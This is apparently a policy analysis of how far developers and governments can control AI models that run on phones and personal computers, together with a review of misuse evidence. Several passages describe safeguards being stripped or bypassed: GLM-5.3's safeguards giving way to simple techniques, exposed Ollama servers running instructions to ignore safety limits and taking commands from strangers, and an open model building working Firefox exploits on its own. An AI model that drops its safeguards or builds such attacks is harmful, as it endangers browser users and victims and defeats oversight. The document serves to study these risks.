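| ABI Research: over 95% of smartphones support on-device generative AI by 2030 | More than 5% of phones sold in 2030 can't run any generative model offline |

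## Which controls still reach a model on a user's own device

As small models improve, people could move more of their AI use from data centres to their own phones and computers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every user at short notice. When the model runs on a user's device, the company's power to cut off that user depends on whether it still controls the software.

### What a company can do on its own servers

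On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing access for every customer. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time.

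A company that runs a model on its own servers also has milder options. It can monitor use, suspend an account, limit how many requests someone makes, fix a fault for everyone at once and keep records for investigators. Anthropic monitored Fable 5 for attempts to get around its safeguards and required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study those attempts. The table shows how much of this is still possible when the model runs on a user's device.

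| Control | On a company's servers | Built into a phone | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes | Filters on the phone, but the maker need not see the prompts | No |
| Suspend a user | Yes | Possible, but the maker may never learn of misuse | No |
| Limit requests | Yes | Yes, most easily for features that use servers | No, only the hardware sets a limit |
| Fix the model | At once, for everyone | Through a system update | Only if the user installs a new version |
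| Withdraw the model | At once | Through a system update | No, though the developer can stop offering it |
| Keep records | Yes | Only what the phone stores | Only what the device stores |

### A model built into the phone

Apple's on-device models are the clearest example of the middle case. Apple uses separate guardrail models for different languages to handle sensitive content, and has testers, including native speakers, try to provoke bad answers. This kind of filter can work offline and without anyone at Apple reading the prompt. It can block a request, but it doesn't alert Apple when someone makes many similar ones.

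Moving the request to a server changes little. Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple itself, so the company has also given up most monitoring and record-keeping on its servers.

Apple's main remaining control is the system update, which can replace the model, change the filters or switch a feature off. An update takes effect only when the phone connects and installs it, so someone who keeps a phone offline can keep the old model.

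A company could also put a closed model on a computer in a form that the owner can't copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes systems that run part of a model inside a sealed area of the processor that other software can't read. Most of these areas are on the CPU. In tests that Gomes cites, GPUs ran models about 12 times as fast on average, so the method currently suits small models.

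### A downloaded model

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can publish a better version but can't make them switch to it (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). Users can also remove the model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall.

Licences do little to restrict home use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Those conditions do not apply to internal use, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

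Governments can still act against the companies that distribute a model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a US ban on a dangerous model would reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and would make the model as unattractive to ordinary businesses as other illegal goods. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in the Interconnects newsletter article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), calls such bans impossible to implement because another country would eventually train and release a similar model.

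How well a ban would work depends largely on the size of the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 TB at 4 bits, so almost anyone who wants to run it at a practical speed needs to rent or own servers. A ban would be a serious obstacle for them. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 15 GB, fits on a cheap USB stick and runs on a gaming card, so a ban on it would be harder to enforce. MacCarthy fairly compares a ban to copyright law, and people have been sharing pirated films of that size for decades despite that law.

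### Why controls on computing power miss small devices

Many AI policies control computing power instead of the models themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains why. Computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" (quoted in Gomes), and very few companies make the chips. A government can find a large data centre, refuse it chips and count the ones it has. The paper is about large-scale computing and recommends leaving small-scale use out of such rules.

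**Training thresholds.** A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model is

6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

Two of the six operations run the model, and the other four calculate how to adjust the weights. The EU's higher threshold is 10²⁵ operations. If a data-centre chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, a training run of that size takes about 2,900 chips 100 days. A developer can hardly do this without a large budget, a supplier and a lot of electricity, all of which leave records.

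Summarising a 1,000-token email in 200 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 19 trillion operations. A phone's processor could do that much arithmetic in half a second. Regulators cannot see any of these summaries, and it would take more than 500 billion of them to reach the threshold.

Customer checks do not reach someone who runs a model on their own laptop. A cloud company can ask who is renting thousands of chips and why, and it has the customer's name, payment details and hours of use. But when training ends, the developer can copy the finished model out of the data centre as an ordinary file. The person who later runs it bought the laptop in a shop and has no account to check.

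**Export limits on chips.** A government can stop a shipment of chips before it leaves the country, but it can't step in each time a chip's owner runs a model. Even data-centre chips are sometimes smuggled past the limits. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up.

These controls can still affect home users indirectly, because a developer with fewer chips may train weaker models or release them later. Once a model's weights are released, the controls no longer affect that model in this way.

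### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for models on "providers", the companies that put the models on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how those duties apply.

| Training computation | Main duties | Exemption for open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²³ operations, for models that generate language or turn text into images or video | Technical documents, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data, and an EU representative for foreign providers | From the documents, the information for other companies and the representative |
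| Over 10²⁵ operations | All of the above, plus model testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | None |

The lower threshold covers many models that run at home. Training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ operations by the formula above. To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and let everyone use, change and share the model free of charge. A licence like Kimi K3's, with special terms for some businesses, would probably not qualify.

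Models for phones and gaming cards almost certainly fall below the higher threshold. A model with 27 billion parameters would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach it, and one with 4 billion would need more than 400 trillion. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. That power matters more for small models, but the Commission has to know about those capabilities first.

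Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model becomes its provider only if the retraining takes more than a third of the original computation. For Llama 3 8B, a gaming card doing 200 trillion useful operations per second would need about 38 years to reach that limit. The Commission set the limit high so that people could adapt models without taking on a large company's paperwork. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users.

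The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, changed who supervises AI products. According to a European Parliament summary, the EU's AI Office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, when the same company or group makes both the product and its underlying model. That probably includes Apple's assistant. National authorities would normally still supervise an app that one company builds on another's open-weight model.

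### What US rules cover

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in August 2026, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the US government's voluntary safety review leaves out open models. MacCarthy finds this illogical. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to release the weights of the next version. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make it safer, so it is a poor reason to skip the review. It is arguably a reason for a stricter review, because the developer can't correct a mistake after release.

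Congress has considered stronger powers. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft would also give AI companies a legal duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). For an open-weight model, powers like these are useful mainly before release.

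Export rules apply to the most powerful gaming cards. Under the US Commerce Department's October 2023 rule, a chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A gaming card needs permission for export to China if it scores 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300 and the RTX 5090 about 6,700. For gaming cards at or above that threshold, the exporter could notify the department in advance instead of applying for a full licence.

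Nvidia responded with slightly slower cards for China that score just under the limit. The score measures arithmetic speed and does not count memory. One of these cards, the original RTX 5090 D, kept the RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory and its full memory bandwidth, so it should generate text about as fast for a single user. The rule hindered training more than local inference. The department has revised its chip controls several times since 2023, and a worldwide system of caps announced in January 2025 lasted only until that May.

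### Ord's argument about inference

Sastry's group wrote before reasoning models became common. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that training thresholds become less reliable when a model can improve its answers by using more inference, the computation that produces each answer. He cites an estimate that increasing inference tenfold can help as much as increasing training computation 3 to 10 times. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference.

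Ord expects this to also weaken customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls, because many more companies can supply inference than can host a huge training run. Open-weight models would become somewhat less important, since anyone who downloads one still has to pay for all that inference. The exception is someone who needs only a few very good answers, for example about a weapon.

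The general argument holds for phones, but gaming PCs are an exception. A OnePlus 15 running a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 33 hours, and about 15 full charges of a small phone battery, to write two million tokens, which is 10,000 times the length of a 200-token summary. A 24 GB gaming card running an 8-billion-parameter model could write that many in as little as two and a half hours.

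Ord does not conclude that governments should drop thresholds. Extra inference often stops helping after a point, and the models with the most training also benefit from it, so they are still likely to be the most capable. This supports the proposal in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) to use thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing. Ord suggests testing what models can do with a large inference budget, which the EU's power of designation would allow.

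A fixed threshold for training computation permits more capable models on home computers every year, because developers keep getting the same scores from smaller models.

### Controls that travel with the weights

A developer can also make a model less dangerous before releasing it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company found that hacking ability had grown as a by-product of general training, and removed security-related material from two training stages while keeping ordinary coding tasks.

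Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each had three attempts to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into working attacks. Maier (2026) describes the test in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and Constantin (2026) also gives the scores of two other models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
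|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier rightly calls the comparison valuable and the effect modest. The result also comes from a company's own test. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what attackers can already do, and it says that closed models available for at least three months are still better at hacking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored higher than the released Kimi, already runs in compressed form on a MacBook Air.

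Removing facts may work better than removing skills. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge but lost no measurable ability in other subjects. Teaching them that knowledge later was far harder than teaching it to models with ordinary safeguards. The filtered models could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

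The two cases probably differ because a model has to store an obscure fact but can piece together a hacking technique from ordinary programming knowledge. Small models have little room for facts anyway, and a developer can't remove programming knowledge without ruining the model for programmers.

Testing and staged release give a developer time to find problems. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers from 23 October and, in its announcement, promised to release the weights by 4 November. It could still have changed or withdrawn the model during those 12 days, which is long enough to notice an obvious fault but very short for a thorough outside study.

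If a company keeps its best model closed, defenders gain more time to repair software, but only the few months until an open model catches up.

### Controls inside the chip

Some researchers want to build controls into the hardware. Gomes describes FlexHEG, a proposal to add a tamper-proof "guarantee processor" to AI chips to check whether their owners follow agreed rules. A chip could hold a licence that it verifies offline, and it would slow down or stop if the owner let the licence expire. Gomes suggests starting with three rules that would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and require regular check-ins.

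The proposal is mainly for data-centre chips, and extending it to consumer devices would be much harder. Phones and PCs already in use would lack the controls, and people keep these devices for years. A licence that covers only the chip would do little about a harmful prompt. To stop one, the chip or its software would have to recognise which model is running and what the user is asking, which would mean inspecting private activity on a personal computer. A government could use the same mechanism to block political speech or disable its critics' computers.

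Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining is a discouraging precedent for restricting what a chip can be used for. In 2021 it slowed Ethereum mining on some gaming cards, hoping to leave more of them for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally published a driver that lifted the limit on one card, and by the following year outside software had overcome the limit on the rest. Dangerous AI use would be much harder to restrict than mining, because mining repeats one known calculation, while language models use the same matrix multiplications as photo editing and games.

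### The case for local use

The lack of these controls is also the main attraction of local models. A patient can ask about an illness, or a journalist can work on leaked documents, without a company keeping a copy. Someone already running a model offline can keep using it even if their government blocks chatbot websites.

Local models also protect users from the decisions of a few companies and governments. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people, none of whom could do anything about the withdrawal. Interconnects expects governments and other institutions to turn to open models to avoid depending on one or a few companies for powerful AI.

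The problem is greatest in countries with little computing power of their own. A 2024 count that Gomes cites found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and GPUs for rent in 30 of them. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models whatever the United States does, so stopping American releases would mostly push these users to Chinese models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also wants lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

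Access to weights also helps safety research. Outsiders can examine a model's internals, repeat an experiment on the same version and retrain the model for a language that large companies neglect. The *International AI Safety Report* lists better oversight as a benefit of openness but warns that flaws found in open models can also expose flaws in closed ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that a mix of open and closed models spreads defensive tools more widely.

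Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions could reduce safety by driving people to services that nobody supervises. There is little evidence for this. In one survey Gomes cites, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned public AI tools. That is good evidence that people ignore workplace bans, but those tools mostly run on their providers' servers, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if developers stopped releasing weights.

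These benefits are strongest for the small models that most people can run, which are also the least capable of serious harm. Models near the frontier are the hard cases. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, warns that open models with growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer cannot take back a model it released too early, but it can still release one it has held back for too long, though everyone who could have used it will have gone without it in the meantime.

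## What incidents and misuse studies show

The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it on their own computers, so evidence of misuse comes from charities that find illegal images, security companies that collect malicious programs, and researchers who scan the internet or stage attacks themselves. A case is evidence about on-device AI only if the model could have run on a phone or personal computer. Even then, the person might have done the same thing with a cloud model or without AI.

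### Abuse imagery

The clearest harm linked to models on people's own computers is child sexual abuse imagery. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of abuse (IWF, *Harm without limits*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. About 65% of the AI videos fell into the most extreme category, compared with 43% of illegal videos not made with AI.

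In October the IWF (2026) said it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512, an increase of 40%. Because this compares six months with twelve, the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. The figures count what the charity found, so they also depend on how many people report images and where its analysts look.

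These totals don't separate images made on home computers from images made with online services. The evidence for local use comes mainly from what offenders write to each other. The IWF calls open models that run locally the "tool of choice" for offenders. Some dark web forums warn against cloud models and ban users who try them, because a company might keep records that identify the user. In one forum, analysts found 202 models adapted to make such images, including some adapted to depict real victims.

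The IWF says that a standard consumer laptop or desktop is enough to adapt an image model. Open image models with about a billion parameters have existed since 2022, and they take up about 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The memory shortage and new process nodes make little difference to models this small. Video models are usually larger, so a standard laptop or desktop may not be enough for the videos.

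### A ransomware prototype

PromptLock is a research prototype from New York University of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. It used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write parts of its code as it ran. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the program, which it named PromptLock and described as the first AI-powered ransomware. ESET said it had not seen PromptLock in any actual attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-Powered Ransomware*. Two days after the announcement, ESET learned that the program came from the university, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

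The model has 20 billion parameters and takes up about 11 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so a gaming card with 16 GB can run it. PromptLock is therefore good evidence that a model that can run on consumer hardware can automate parts of an attack in a laboratory. NYU Tandon says the attacks needed no coding knowledge, but a doctoral researcher and colleagues built the system, so the experiment doesn't show that a novice could have built it.

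One complete run of the PromptLock ransomware used about 23,000 tokens, which would cost about 70 cents through commercial services, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. iTnews suggests that open models could help less skilled attackers by removing this cost, but 70 cents would hardly deter anyone. That price, about $30 per million tokens, is presumably for an expensive closed model. At the 14 cents per million tokens that hosting companies charged for Qwen3-8B in 2025, the same run would cost less than a cent. A local model's main advantage for a criminal is that no company can notice the requests and close the account.

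### Computers open to the internet

Internet scans can show how many people run local models only when their computers accept requests from the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on, but an owner can change one setting to make it reachable from the internet, often without a password. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the security research group and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries over 293 days.

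Far fewer were reachable at any one time. More than a third appeared in the scans only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all sightings. Home internet addresses also change, so the scans may have counted one computer several times. Censys' *Ollama Drama* separately counted only about 10,600 exposed copies of the program, many of them at cloud and hosting companies.

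It is also unclear how many of the 175,108 were in people's homes. In one classification, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. In another, 32% were on telecom and home networks, and another 32% were with the largest cloud companies. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% were unclassified. Most of the models were small enough to run on consumer hardware. About 72% of the compressed or full-size copies used 4-bit formats, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters.

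SentinelLABS could read some settings but not the prompts or answers. Nearly half of the computers offered models that could operate other software. At least 201, or about 0.1%, had standard instructions to ignore safety limits. That number is a minimum because SentinelLABS couldn't read the instructions on many computers. People remove these limits for many reasons, including fiction and security research, so the number doesn't measure criminal use.

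SentinelLABS considers the most severe risk to be models that can operate other software and that their owners have left open without a password. A stranger could get such a model to run commands or reveal private files. Strangers could also use the exposed computers to write spam or fraudulent messages while the owners paid for the electricity, or send traffic through a home connection so that it appeared to come from an ordinary household. SentinelLABS presents these as risks and reports no confirmed case. A scan for exposed computers would miss anyone who leaves Ollama on its normal setting, which presumably includes most people who use it at home.

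### The attacks on Firefox

The most serious result comes from an experiment with a much larger model. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the source code of its Firefox browser before the update reaches users. An attacker can study a fix to find the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build such an attack on its own.

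For each Firefox release, the model had up to 48 hours and could use only information that was public at the time. It produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

Repeating the attack costs $1,000 once everything is in place. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. About the same amount spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attempts should be harder.

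GLM-5.3 almost certainly ran in data centres. Ament and colleagues don't name the hardware, but they give their spending as "API costs" and say that no provider's safeguards stopped them. An API is the connection through which a program uses a company's servers. SemiAnalysis puts the model in the 744-billion-parameter class, which means about 400 GB of weights at 4 bits. Its predecessor, GLM-5, takes up 241 GB at 2 bits, according to freeCodeCamp's *GPT-5.4 vs GLM-5* (2026). That version just fits in a Mac with 256 GB of memory, but it loses some quality.

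Speed would be a problem even with such a Mac. freeCodeCamp lists hosted GLM-5 at up to $1 per million input tokens. At that price, $1,000 buys a billion tokens, and processing them in 48 hours takes about 5,800 tokens per second. A home computer that managed 500 per second would need 23 days. This estimate is rough because hosting companies charge more for output and less for text they have already processed. But Firefox now gets an update every week, so an attack that takes several weeks would probably come too late.

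Z.ai has also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which may change this. It has 320 billion parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits it takes up about 173 GB. The blogger jyn warns in *a year to fix security* that people can run it on expensive consumer hardware, such as a 256 GB Mac Studio that costs about $9,500. The warning is reasonable, but the Firefox results are for the full model and don't show that Flash could do the same. Renting would also be cheaper than buying the Mac for someone planning a few attacks at $1,000 each.

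### Reports of hacking with open models

There is less evidence from real attacks. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Axios doesn't report what hardware the attackers used. "Open-source" may describe only the agent software, which can send requests to a closed model in the cloud.

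In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the restrictions on GLM-5.2. The discussions are evidence of interest in a model as large as GLM-5.3, but they don't show that anyone completed an attack.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the newer model's safeguards. In simulated attacks, simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open models, but the Firefox experiment supports this finding, because Z.ai's own service didn't block it. The strength of the safeguards matters less when the model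 runs on a user's own hardware, since the user can remove them.

### Would it have happened anyway?

| Case | Hardware needed | Would it have happened without a local model? |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images | An ordinary laptop or desktop | Less often, probably, because some offenders avoid the cloud |
| PromptLock | A computer with a 16 GB gaming card | Yes, a cloud model could have done the same work, but this was not a crime |
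| Exposed Ollama computers | Mostly consumer hardware, plus rented servers | Unknown, because the scan recorded no misuse |
| Attacks on Firefox | Data-centre servers in practice | Yes, the model almost certainly ran in the cloud |
| Attack on Taiwan's government | Not reported | Unknown |

Only the abuse imagery gives a fairly direct reason to think that local models make a difference. Forum users say they avoid cloud services because of monitoring, which a home computer lacks. Without local models, though, they might have shared other illegal material instead, and offenders outside those forums do use online services. The IWF also found AI-generated abuse images on chatbot websites. Local models therefore probably add to the harm, but these figures are not enough to calculate how much.

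Open weights were the important factor in the Firefox case. The model didn't run on a personal computer, so limits on home computers would not have prevented it. A closed model already had the ability. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes, but the company limited access to that model. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to seven months in hacking, and once a model's weights are open, any company with enough servers can offer it. An attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen its customers or rent the servers directly.

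It is harder to tell what people could do without a model when they want advice on a dangerous task, such as making a biological weapon. The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues imply that an ordinary model with 6.9 billion parameters picks up some relevant knowledge. But answering test questions is different from helping someone complete a task, and much of what a small model knows is also on the web. A convincing trial would randomly assign people to use a search engine alone, a search engine and a small local model, or a search engine and a cloud model, and compare how far they get. PromptLock and the Firefox experiment had no such comparison groups, so they show what a model can do but not how much it adds to a person's abilities.

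### Missing records

A cloud company can search its logs for misuse and publish what it finds. With a local model, an investigator usually needs the device itself or output that reveals how it was made. Image files sometimes contain the model's name, but the IWF notes that people can often remove it. A fraudulent email written with a local model looks the same as one written with a cloud model or by hand.

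If investigators can identify the local model in only 1 of every 100 crimes that involve one, there is a 37% chance that they will identify none in 100 such crimes. The real detection rate is unknown and surely differs by crime, but a short list of confirmed cases is weak evidence that little misuse occurs. Misuse can also be reported in error, as when PromptLock was mistaken for two days for the first case of its kind.

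Model size is better evidence about severe harm, because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting a crime. The open-weight models that are best at hacking need hundreds of gigabytes of memory at 4 bits, far more than a phone or gaming card has. Running one from flash storage avoids the memory limit but is slow, which is a problem for an attack that has to succeed before the next update. The memory limit doesn't protect against abuse imagery, which small models can already produce. It also protects less against hacking each time developers get the same ability from a smaller model.
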